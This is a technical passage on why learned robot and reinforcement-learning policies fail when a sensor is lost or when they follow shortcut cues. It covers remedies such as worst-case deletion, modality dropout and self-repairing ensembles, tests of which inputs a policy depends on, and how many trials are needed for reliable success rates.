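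An agent has to keep exploring when avoidance hides the evidence that its rule is wrong. In Lee and colleagues' game, half of the bees that a trapped player avoids are friendly, so approaching one as a test loses an average of 1 point. If ten tests reveal the right rule, the player loses about 10 points but then earns 4 more per block, which makes up the loss in two and a half blocks. A player who already has the right rule avoids only dangerous bees, so every test loses 3 points. For a robot, a failed test may also break something. Exploration is therefore worth more when changes are frequent and the agent has plenty of time left to use what it learns.

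Information from elsewhere can replace some of this exploration. When Lee and colleagues showed people the outcome for every bee, including those they avoided, more than 60% eventually learned the new rule. A robot would need a simulator or a person to supply such outcomes. Learning by watching others requires less information. In two of three experiments on social learning, trapped players were significantly more likely to escape when they could see another player's choices, even without seeing the results. They struggled to learn from partners who also followed poor rules, so watching others works best when someone nearby already uses the missing input.

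## Loss of an input the agent depends on

If one of a robot's two cameras fails, the other still shows the cup, but this helps only if the policy has learned to use the remaining camera. Training with two working cameras does little to encourage that. In the two-cue example, an agent trained on both cues did worse when S got stuck at zero than an agent trained on C alone.

An agent can fail in the same way even when its inputs are perfect copies of each other. When two inputs both equalled Y exactly but one came in larger units, training stopped at effective weights of about 0.99 and 0.01. If the sensor with the larger weight later reads zero, the estimate is 0.01Y and the error is 0.98, almost as bad as always guessing 0, even though the other sensor still provides everything needed for a perfect estimate. *DIPOLE* (2025) calls this modality collapse, where a policy relies on whichever kind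 of input is easier to fit and underuses the rest.

Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, measured the damage with depth cameras, which record the distance to each point in view but leave holes where the measurement fails. They trained a simulated arm to pick up a cube using colour pictures and depth. Some policies had complete depth in training and then met holes in about 16% of the wrist camera's view, a rate based on measurements from a real camera. The table shows success rates in percent for three image networks:

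| Image network | Colour only | Complete depth throughout | Holes only after training | Holes throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48 | 58 | 44 | 47 |
| DINOv2 | 76 | 86 | 62 | 78 |
| MoGe-2 | 69 | 79 | 42 | 69 |

With MoGe-2, a policy trained without depth succeeded 69% of the time using colour images. A policy that had learned to rely on depth succeeded only 42% of the time with the same images. With ResNet-18, the rates were 48% and 44%, a difference that could be due to chance. Training with the holes in the depth data prevented this drop but also removed the benefit of depth. When Rasool and colleagues gave the policies trained this way depth from a different scene, their success rates barely changed, so these policies had learned to ignore the sensor.

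An agent can also come to depend on a sensor it doesn't need. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023), an agent trained with SAC was highly sensitive to the value of one uninformative sensor. Adding noise to that sensor during training taught the agent to ignore it.

### Training against the worst deletion

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, designed a classifier for the case where inputs disappear after training and the most useful ones go first. Each example i has inputs xᵢ and a right answer yᵢ of +1 or −1, and the classifier answers with the sign of the score w·xᵢ. An imaginary adversary may set any K inputs of each example to zero. Training minimises

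½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max [1 − yᵢ(w·x̃ᵢ)]₊

x̃ᵢ is the example after the deletion, and the maximum is over all deletions the adversary could choose. [z]₊ is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so an example adds no loss once its score has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1. C sets how heavily the objective penalizes errors relative to large weights.

Input j contributes yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ towards the right answer, so the adversary can easily find the most damaging deletion by choosing the K inputs with the largest contributions.

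Suppose two cameras always agree about which side a cup belongs on, but one gives a signal of 3y and the other a signal of y. With a large C, the two kinds of training give these scores in favour of the right answer:

| Training | Weights | Both work | Strong camera fails | Weak camera fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (K = 0) | 0.3 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Worst case (K = 1) | 0.33 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

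Ordinary training finds the smallest weights that bring the total to 1, and most of that total comes from the strong camera. If that camera fails, a stray contribution of just over 0.1 from another input is enough to reverse the decision. Worst-case training makes each camera sufficient by itself, but it also makes the weak camera's weight ten times larger, so any noise in that camera's picture has ten times the effect.

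The downside is different when the agent has to estimate a number, because overshooting is then also an error. With the two perfect copies of Y, the weights with the smallest worst-case error are 2/3 and 2/3, which give an error of 1/9 whether one sensor fails or both work. An agent that could identify the failed sensor could avoid this error by using weights of 1/2 and 1/2 when both work and a weight of 1 on the working sensor when one fails.

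Globerson and Roweis compared their method with a standard linear classifier on pairs of handwritten digits, with 50 training examples of each digit. After training, they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random, and their classifier's error rose less than the standard classifier's. On one collection of emails, their classifier also identified spam better when no words were missing. But they chose K, the number of deletions the classifier is trained to withstand, using held-out examples with the same number of deletions as the test, and a designer may not know in advance how many inputs will fail.

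Their adversary can delete different inputs from each example, which is more pessimistic than assuming that a sensor breaks and stays broken. They also considered an adversary that must delete the same K inputs from every example. That version seems much harder to solve, and trying every set is practical only for small problems. For example, there are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose 10 pixels out of 784.

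When only one input is missing, it is feasible to test every possibility. Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026) used this in *Admissable* to bring worst-case deletion to reinforcement learning. Their agent loses one input for a whole episode, and extra binary inputs show which one is missing. Every 5,000 steps, they measure the agent's total reward without each input in turn, then choose future deletions with probabilities inversely proportional to those rewards. If the agent earns 1,000 without one joint sensor and 4,000 without another, it is four times as likely to lose the first as the second.

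They compared this with deleting inputs uniformly at random on three simulated walking robots, over five training runs each. When the most important input was lost, their agents earned more reward than agents trained with uniform deletion, and the advantage grew with the number of inputs, which ranged from 11 to 105. With 105 inputs, uniform deletion removes any particular one in only about 1% of episodes, so an agent gets little practice without the one that matters most. Averaging performance over all failures can also hide this weakness. Stahlhofen and colleagues have not yet tested the loss of several inputs at once.

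### Dropping whole sensors

Modality dropout removes an entire kind of input at random during training. Ordinary dropout switches off individual units in a network, so some information from every sensor usually still gets through. In *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) used modality dropout to train agents to drive in a car-racing simulator. The agents received input from the car's physical state, a laser scanner and a camera. Training used each of the seven possible combinations of one or more inputs equally often.

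When a source is missing, Liu and colleagues' method scales up the rest to keep the total input at about the same level. The multiplier is the total number of features divided by the number still available. The camera supplies 87.9% of the features, so without it the others are multiplied by about 8. In the example with two perfect copies of Y, this rule would double the surviving reading, and an agent that weights each copy by 1/2 would make no error in any of the three conditions. But the rule works only if something detects the failure, which Liu and colleagues assumed in their tests.

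Agents trained without sensor dropout did much worse when they lost the camera, and ordinary dropout did not prevent this. Agents trained with sensor dropout could still drive with both the camera and the laser blocked, though their final training scores were slightly lower than those of agents that always had every sensor.

Modality dropout has helped some robot policies much less. In *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning*, Ismkhan and Bouchahcia (2026) compared policies on three groups of LIBERO tasks with either the fixed or the wrist camera missing. The BESO-ACT policy succeeded between 0.4% and 20.4% of the time, depending on the tasks and the camera. When trained with modality dropout, it never succeeded more than 4% of the time.

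### Dropping the input the policy favours

Random dropout takes no account of which input the policy relies on. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) removed the dominant one instead. Their two-armed robot has three kinds of input: pictures from three cameras, a language instruction, and the electric currents in its motors, which reflect contact with objects. Each training step works as follows:

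1. For some of the examples in the batch, blank out the kind of input that was dominant at the previous step. Each example has probability ρ of losing it.
2. Run the policy and average its attention weights over all layers and attention heads.
3. Add up the attention that goes to each kind of input and divide by the total. This gives three shares, p_vision, p_language and p_state, which sum to 1.
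4. Update the policy to reduce the loss L = L_task − λH(p).
5. Record the input with the largest share as the target for the next step.

L_task measures the error in the predicted actions, and H(p) = −Σ p·log p is the entropy of the three shares. Entropy is highest, at log 3 or about 1.10, when the shares are equal. If vision had a share of 0.95 and the others had 0.025 each, the entropy would be about 0.23. With λ = 0.001, moving from that split to equal shares lowers the loss by about 0.0009.

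The dropout probability ρ started at zero and reached 0.6 by step 60,000 of 300,000. From step 240,000 it fell back to zero, so the policy finished training with all its inputs. While dropout was on, it targeted vision in 51% of steps, the motor currents in 45% and language in 5%.

Shikada and colleagues tested the finished policies on six tasks, with five trials per task in each condition. In the vision-loss condition, every time the robot planned its next group of movements, there was a 10% chance that it received no pictures from any camera. The table shows the number of successes:

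| Task | Ordinary, all inputs | Ordinary, vision loss | Targeted, all inputs | Targeted, vision loss | Random, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand a bottle up | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Put rubbish in a bin | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Total out of 30 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 4 |

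The difference between 2 and 15 successes under vision loss is too large to attribute to chance. The results for single tasks are much less certain. A policy with a true success rate of 80% would succeed three or fewer times in five trials about a quarter of the time, so the apparent improvement at pulling out the plug when vision failed is probably due to chance.

The targeted policy never closed the zipper, even with all its inputs, because it did not grasp the pull tab in any trial. The ordinary policy closed it three times. Shikada and colleagues suggest that weaker dependence on vision may make precise grasping harder, though they haven't established this.

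It is also unclear how much the targeting contributed, because the random version both ignored dominance when choosing which input to drop and lacked the entropy term. No test used targeted dropout without the entropy term, or random dropout with it. Before dropout began, the entropy term alone had already brought the shares to 0.37 for vision, 0.34 for the motor currents and 0.29 for language, and they were the same at the end of training. In the random version, vision ended with a share of 0.95, but that doesn't explain why this version succeeded only 4 times with every input present, since vision also dominated in the ordinary policy, which succeeded 14 times.

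The attention shares are also an imperfect measure of how much the policy depends on each input. An attention penalty had already failed to stop π0 from following the picture instead of the instruction. In this case, part of the network mixes information from the pictures and the instruction before the method measures attention, and the entropy term directly rewards equal shares. The robot's behaviour is better evidence. When movements planned without vision arrived, the ordinary policy's commands jumped by 3.1 times their usual amount on average, compared with 2.3 times for the targeted policy.

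The test covered brief interruptions, after which the robot could see again. Shikada and colleagues did not test a permanent camera failure, which would be harder to cope with.

### Filling in what is missing

An agent can also estimate a missing input from the remaining ones. Ismkhan and Bouchahcia's system stores a library of demonstrations. When a camera fails, the system finds demonstrations whose other inputs resemble the current ones and combines their stored camera features into a substitute. It then uses the completed observation to choose which recorded movements to replay. With one camera missing, the system succeeded between 44% and 73% of the time, while the best of the other methods never exceeded 30%.

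These figures are weaker evidence of how well the system copes without a camera than they seem. The system chooses its movements from the first observation and then replays them without taking another. It does well partly because new attempts in LIBERO closely resemble the demonstrations. If an object moved halfway through an attempt, the robot could not respond.

Filling in also helped with holes in depth images, which Rasool and colleagues filled with the nearest valid distance. When an accompanying map still marked the filled pixels as missing, both during and after training, the policies made little use of depth and gained nothing measurable from it. When the map marked every pixel as valid, success was 7 to 11 percentage points higher than with colour alone, close to the gain from complete depth. Marking an input as incomplete can therefore lead a network to ignore the parts that still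 work. However, the holes in these tests were scattered at random, and a filled hole over the object itself could give the robot a false distance.

### Agents without fixed input positions

Most networks expect each sensor at a fixed place in their input. If a technician swaps two cables, the network applies the wrong weights to both readings. Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, built agents that work out what each input is from how it behaves. Every input goes through its own copy of the same small network. From the input's recent values and the agent's previous action, this network computes a vector kᵢ that helps identify the signal. The agent then combines the current values vᵢ into

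m = Σᵢ σ(q · kᵢ) vᵢ

where q is a fixed vector and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The agent uses several such vectors q and so gets several sums, which it passes to its policy. Reordering the inputs only reorders the terms, so the sums stay the same. The previous action helps because two joints of a walking robot may produce similar readings but respond to different commands.

In one task, the agent had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart, using five inputs. An ordinary network scored 593 on average, but 38 when the inputs were shuffled. Tang and Ha's agent scored 472 without shuffling and 471 with it. With five extra channels of noise, it scored 461, although they had to halve the output of its first layer by hand to allow for the extra terms. On a simulated four-legged robot, shuffling cut an ordinary network's score from 2,700 to 232, while their agent scored 2,576 with shuffled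 inputs.

The same design can accept fewer inputs. Tang and Ha cut the screen of the video game Pong into patches, shuffled them and hid some. Agents did worse as more of the screen was hidden. An agent trained with 80% of the patches hidden rarely won, but it did fairly well once it could see the whole screen. Accepting fewer inputs doesn't replace the lost information, so an agent that never sees the ball will still miss it.

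This flexibility lowers the agents' scores when nothing is wrong, because they need time at the start of each episode to identify their inputs. For the same reason, they do badly when the inputs change often. When the inputs were reshuffled every 25 steps, the pole-balancing score fell to 107, and the Pong agent lost almost every point. Training also took a lot of computation, with the pole-balancing agent alone needing about 57 million simulated episodes over three days on 256 processors. The design doesn't protect the agent's outputs, so swapping the wires to two motors would still make it fail.

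A later design, *AnyMorph* (2022), also uses attention to combine sensor readings. As random noise replaced the readings from a growing share of a simulated robot's sensors, *AnyMorph* kept more of its performance than earlier methods on all eight tasks tested.

### Repair while the agent is running

The methods so far prepare an agent before it goes into use. Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, let it keep learning after a sensor fails, without rewards or correct actions from an expert. Their controller is an ensemble, a group of networks that each propose an action:

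1. During training, each network learns to imitate an expert from its own random subset of the sensor readings. A broken sensor then misleads only the networks that use it.
2. In use, each network n gives a proposed action μₙ and a variance σₙ², which is large when the network is unsure.
3. The controller combines the proposals one at a time. If the combined action so far is μ̄ with variance σ̄², the next network moves it to μ̄ + k(μₙ − μ̄), where k = σ̄²/(σ̄² + σₙ²).
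4. The controller carries out an action based on the result and treats the final μ̄ as the correct answer. Every network adjusts its weights to make that answer more likely, and the adjustment counts for more in networks that were less sure.

Suppose a network unaffected by a broken sensor outputs +1 with a variance of 0.1, and an affected network outputs −1 with a variance of 0.9. Then k = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1, and the combined action is 1 + 0.1 · (−2) = 0.8. Both networks then learn towards 0.8, a small correction for the first and a large one for the second.

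This works only if networks have low confidence when they are confused. If the second network had been as confident as the first, the combined action would have been 0, and the good network would have moved as far towards the bad one as the bad one moved towards it. The method doesn't check the combined action against what happens in the world.

Lemmel and colleagues tested ensembles of networks on a simulated four-legged robot. In the first test, they added a constant 0.1 to the reading of one leg's angle, as might happen after a hard knock, and the robot could no longer walk. Ensembles in which each network received a different subset of about 50% or 70% of the readings recovered close to their original performance within 100 episodes. With learning switched off, the robot stayed unable to move. An ensemble whose networks all received every reading did not recover even with learning on,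 because the shifted reading affected every network.

In the second test, a joint sensor failed and read zero from then on. Learning improved the robot's performance significantly, but even the best ensemble recovered only partly. One likely reason is that a network can learn to correct for a constant offset in a shifted sensor, but a dead sensor provides no information about the joint's angle. The networks would have to infer that angle from other readings and the robot's recent movements.

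Lemmel and colleagues tested the method only on simulated robots, with three random seeds and one kind of sensor fault at a time. A physical robot would have to avoid serious damage while relearning to walk.

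## How to find out which inputs an agent depends on

The right remedy depends on which inputs the agent relies on, and its training score doesn't show that. Researchers use three checks that are easy to confuse: whether the network contains information about an input, how much attention it gives the input, and whether changing the input changes the action. Only the last directly tests dependence.

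### Information, attention and influence

Researchers test whether a network contains some piece of information by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to read it from the network's internal signals. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with a test of influence in a network that counts shapes in a picture. They copied internal signals from one picture's run into another's and checked whether the count changed. In the middle layers, copying the signals from the shapes' patches could change the answer from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count poorly there. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from those patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying their signals no longer changed the answer.

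Robot policies show a similar gap. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept a scene fixed and asked for a different object from the one paired with that scene in training. Probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, but the robots usually went for the old one. The probes' success is not very surprising, because they read the signals at the words of the instruction, which name the object.

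Attention can also mislead about how much an agent depends on an input. Jiang and colleagues estimated that the instruction supplied about 26% to 28% of the attention-based input to π0.5's actions on LIBERO, but 1.7% on RoboTwin, another simulated benchmark. Yet replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut success by about a third on both, from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO's Object tasks and from 72.8% to 48.9% on RoboTwin's standard tasks.

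### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | Failure it can reveal in the cup robot | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect attention | Heavy weight on the wall | A shortcut that works through a small weight |
| Remove or replace a channel | Helplessness without the fixed camera | A shortcut within a channel the robot needs, such as the cup's colour in the picture |
| Change one cue and hold the rest fixed | An ignored instruction | What the robot follows instead |
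| Cross cues that were paired in training | Sorting by colour against the instruction | A shortcut through a cue that nobody crossed |

Removing a channel shows what happens when it fails, but a drop in success doesn't prove that the robot needed the information. A blank picture or a random sentence may disrupt the network simply because it is unfamiliar. For example, Lian and colleagues' policy solved almost all of LIBERO's Object tasks without any instruction, so a drop in success with a random sentence wouldn't show that those tasks require one. Replacing the input with a normal value from another episode partly avoids the problem of unfamiliarity.

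The success rate after a replacement can also mislead. *DeRail* (2026) replaced the pictures given to several policies, and two of them still succeeded in about 7% of LIBERO's Goal tasks, largely by accident. When the instruction changed instead, a robot could fail the task but carry out a different, recognisable one. Testers therefore need to record what the robot tried to do.

They also need to let each attempt run to the end. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) points out that an input's role may vary between stages of a task, and that changing an input affects everything the robot observes later.

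Training a new policy without the channel instead tests whether a robot could learn to manage without it. *Let It Be Simple* made this comparison more precise by restarting policies with and without proprioception from the same positions. The policy without proprioception completed 5.6% of the runs, while the other completed nearly all of them.

Changing one cue tests its influence more directly. In Jiang and colleagues' simulated tests, the four policies went for the requested object in 0.5% to 13.0% of attempts and for the original one in 86.5% to 98.3%. Both objects were visible and within reach. On a real robot, the two policies tested went for the original object in 80.8% and 94.2% of attempts.

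A single change may not show what the robot follows instead. If the cup robot still puts a blue cup on the left when the word changes to "right", it may be going by colour, or it may always put cups on the left.

### The crossed-cue test

To separate these explanations, the crossed-cue test uses every combination of the two cues:

| | "Left" | "Right" |
|---|---|---|
| Blue cup | Trained: both cues point left | Crossed: colour points left, instruction points right |
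| White cup | Crossed: colour points right, instruction points left | Trained: both cues point right |

Let p be the share of attempts in which the robot goes right, with B and W for the cup's colour and L and R for the word. The average effects of the two cues are

instruction effect = ½[(p_BR − p_BL) + (p_WR − p_WL)]
colour effect = ½[(p_WL − p_BL) + (p_WR − p_BR)]

A robot that follows the instruction has an instruction effect of 1 and a colour effect of 0, and one that sorts by colour has an instruction effect of 0 and a colour effect of 1. If a robot always goes left, both effects are 0. If it obeys half of the crossed instructions and goes by colour in the other half, both are ½.

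Some robots do neither task when the cues conflict, so testers should count those attempts separately. *When Listening Becomes Easier* defines the shortcut rate as the percentage of attempts in which the robot does the wrong task. In its LIBERO test, an attempt counted as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer the wrong bowl position when it first closed.

Reporting only the ratio between the two cues would hide how often the robot does anything useful. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, make this point about image classifiers. A model that recognises shapes 8% of the time and textures 2% has the same ratio as one that scores 80% and 20%. They also warn that one cue may win because the test images show it more clearly.

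A crossed test measures which of two conflicting cues an agent follows. This may differ from how much the agent needs each cue in ordinary use. Earlier tests of image classifiers combined one object's shape with another's texture, and the classifiers tended to follow texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead suppressed one feature at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they scrambled local shape.

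The result may also apply only to the kind of scene tested. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a single policy trained on two kinds of scene. When the instruction was swapped, the policy followed the new one 98% of the time in scenes where only the instruction identified the task, and never in scenes where the layout also identified it. Testing only the first kind would have suggested that the policy reliably follows instructions.

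### Looking for the shortcut inside the network

Robot attempts take time, so *When Listening Becomes Easier* introduces a measure called action margin that needs none. Take a crossed input x, such as a picture of a blue cup with the instruction "right". Let h(x) be the average final-layer signal in the part of the network that produces actions. Then

m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

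Here c_task is the average signal for the trained combination with the same instruction (a white cup with "right"), and c_cue is the average signal for the trained combination with the same visual cue (a blue cup with "left"). The margin lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means the network's signal is closer to c_cue, which represents the shortcut. If the signal is 6 from c_task and 2 from c_cue, and c_task and c_cue are 8 apart, the margin is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5.

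The researchers compared the margin with the shortcut rate for seven models at three sizes of viewpoint difference. Across these 21 combinations, Kendall's rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This makes the margin useful for choosing which models to test first. But the combinations reuse the same seven models and two tasks, and the calculation uses only the first picture of each episode, so it could miss a shortcut that takes effect later.

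Attention knockout helps locate where the shortcut enters. At one layer, the researchers block the action-producing part from attending to one source, such as the pictures or the instruction, and recalculate the margin:

Δm = m_full − m_knockout

If blocking the pictures at one layer lowers the margin from 0.5 to 0.1, Δm is 0.4, so the pictures were pushing the action towards the shortcut at that layer. In the three models examined, visual information did this in early layers. In later layers, SmolVLA used the instruction to correct most of the error, but in models prone to shortcuts this correction was weak or even reversed.

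A third measure, language share, compares how strongly the instruction and the visual cue move the internal signal. Let u be the direction from the average signal for white cups with "right" to the average for blue cups with "left". S_L is the average movement along u when the instruction changes from "right" to "left" and the picture stays the same. S_V is the average movement when the pictures change from white to blue cups and the instruction stays the same. Then

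language share = |S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|)

If S_L is 1 and S_V is 3, the share is 0.25. The calculation is the same as in the crossed-cue test, but it uses internal signals instead of movements. Researchers can use it to track training without having the robot attempt tasks, but a high share doesn't guarantee that the robot will obey, as results from the attention penalty with π0 and π0.5 showed.

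### Following attention through training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) tracks how an agent's reliance on different inputs develops during training. The method uses saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of the input contributes to the network's output. It adds up the saliency values within each labelled object or channel and averages these totals over 50 inputs. The inputs stay the same throughout training, so any change in the resulting profile comes from the network.

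People can read plausible but unsupported explanations into saliency maps, so the researchers also compare training conditions, repeat the analysis with other saliency methods and test the agents' behaviour. In the video game Breakout, agents trained with DQN and a related algorithm ended with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. Changing the bricks' colour made the DQN agents and those trained with the related algorithm fail almost completely, but barely affected the A2C and PPO agents. Changing the colours of the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

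They then tested for overfitting to a redundant input channel. A simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. The buttons never moved, so the arm could find them from its joint angles alone. Other agents, trained with buttons that shifted by 10 cm, attended significantly more to the buttons (p = 0.009).

This fits the idea that the original agents relied on proprioception because the button positions were fixed. But the agents with moving buttons also learned the task far less well, averaging −4.5 against the original agents' 76.4. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the original agents and check whether they still press the old positions.

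### Immediate loss and recovery

If an agent keeps learning after a change, its average score mixes the initial damage with later recovery. Wibowo and colleagues define a shift adaptation score for the whole period after the change, with success measured from 0 to 1:

score = √(Z_final · Z_end) / [1 + (T/H)(1 − G)(1 − Z_end)]

- Z_end is the success rate at the end of the period.
- Z_final = Z_post + (Z_pre − Z_post)(1 − Z_post)/(2 − Z_post), where Z_pre and Z_post are the average success rates before and after the change.
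- T is the time needed to recover to a chosen target, and H is the length of the period. If the agent needs to recover but never reaches the target, T = H.
- G is the gain from the lowest success rate to the final one.

Suppose two cup robots succeed 95% of the time before a change, and the target is 90%. Robot A drops to 10% for 20 attempts and then returns to 95% for the remaining 130. Robot B drops to 70% and stays there.

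| | Just after the change | At the end | Adaptation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 10% | 95% | 0.90 |
| Robot B | 70% | 70% | 0.56 |

Robot A adapts better, but Robot B is the better choice if the owner can't accept 20 attempts with so many failures. If the robots' weights are frozen after training, Robot A never recovers. Wibowo and colleagues therefore report the immediate loss separately, as the difference between the last measurement before the change and the first one after it.

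Their grid experiment shows that this difference can be almost meaningless if the measurements are smoothed. Each success rate was a moving average over 50 episodes, so the first episode after the change could lower it by at most 0.02. When the starting position changed, DQN's success rate immediately fell by the full 0.02, but it later fell to 0.29. It would be better to pause learning at the change and run enough attempts to estimate the new success rate.

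### How many attempts are enough

A success rate from a few attempts is a rough estimate. For k successes in n attempts, the 95% Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for robot training trials, runs between

[k/n + z²/(2n) ± z√((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 23% to 88% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
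| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 0 of 30 | 0% | 0% to 11% |

Shikada and colleagues' robot folded a towel in three of five attempts, which is so few that the policy could usually fail or nearly always work. The pen-picking robot failed all 30 attempts on a higher table. That result is much more informative, though the robot's true success rate there could still be 10%.

Detecting small differences takes many more attempts. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that a tester needs about 356 independent attempts per policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Crossed tests often need fewer, because a shortcut can move the success rate from nearly 100% to nearly 0%. Ruling out a rare shortcut is harder, since bringing the upper limit of the interval below 5% takes at least 73 crossed attempts in which the agent never uses the shortcut.

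*Physical AI* also warns that attempts may be correlated, for example because they share an operator or a setup. Forty attempts with the cup in one place give little evidence about performance with the cup elsewhere. The interval covers only one trained policy. Task scrubbing worked for π0.5 in two training runs and failed in a third, and no number of attempts with just one of those policies would have revealed this variation between runs.

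### A test plan for the cup robot

Suppose the cup robot's training included a few grey cups, and its owner wants the instruction to decide where each cup goes.

1. Train three copies of the policy with different random seeds, and freeze their weights.
2. Pair recorded pictures of blue cups with "right" and of white cups with "left", then calculate the action margin. A high margin is a reason to test that copy first, but a low one isn't a reason to skip the physical test.
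3. Choose 40 cup positions. At each one, test all four combinations of blue or white cup and "left" or "right", in random order. This gives 80 trained and 80 crossed attempts per copy.
4. Test grey cups at the same positions, half with each instruction. This checks whether the robot can use the instruction when colour gives no guidance.
5. Record whether the robot tries the instructed side, the side that goes with the colour, or neither, and whether it completes the movement. The person who scores the videos shouldn't know which copy is on screen.

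That makes 200 attempts per copy, or less than seven hours at two minutes each. The designer should fix the number of attempts in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look convincing makes the ordinary interval too narrow. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a sequential method for comparing policies that allows early stopping and works with graded scores as well as success or failure.

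A copy that sorts by colour might succeed in all 80 trained attempts, follow the colour in all 80 crossed ones and follow all 40 instructions for grey cups. The interval for its shortcut rate would then be 95% to 100%. Its success with the grey cups would show that the microphone works and that the policy can use the words, so the designer should add demonstrations in which colour and instruction conflict. If the robot also ignored the instructions for grey cups, the designer would first have to check whether the words reach the policy.

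Other failures need separate tests. The designer can switch off each camera in turn, shift the joint readings, repaint the wall and put an unfamiliar cloth on the table. Each change needs 30 attempts, with 30 more under unchanged conditions for comparison. All of these attempts should use the combinations of colour and instruction used in training, so that the colour shortcut doesn't hide the effect of switching off a camera.

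None of this would reveal that the robot spills tea, because every cup so far has been empty. The designer has to list things that never varied in training but could change how the robot should move, such as a cup's contents, its weight or a loose lid, and then vary them in tests. The first tests can use cold water instead of tea.

If the robot will keep learning at home, the designer should repeat each change that caused a failure. Running the first 40 attempts with learning switched off measures the immediate loss. The designer can then switch learning on and record how many attempts the robot needs to recover and how many cups it drops in the meantime.
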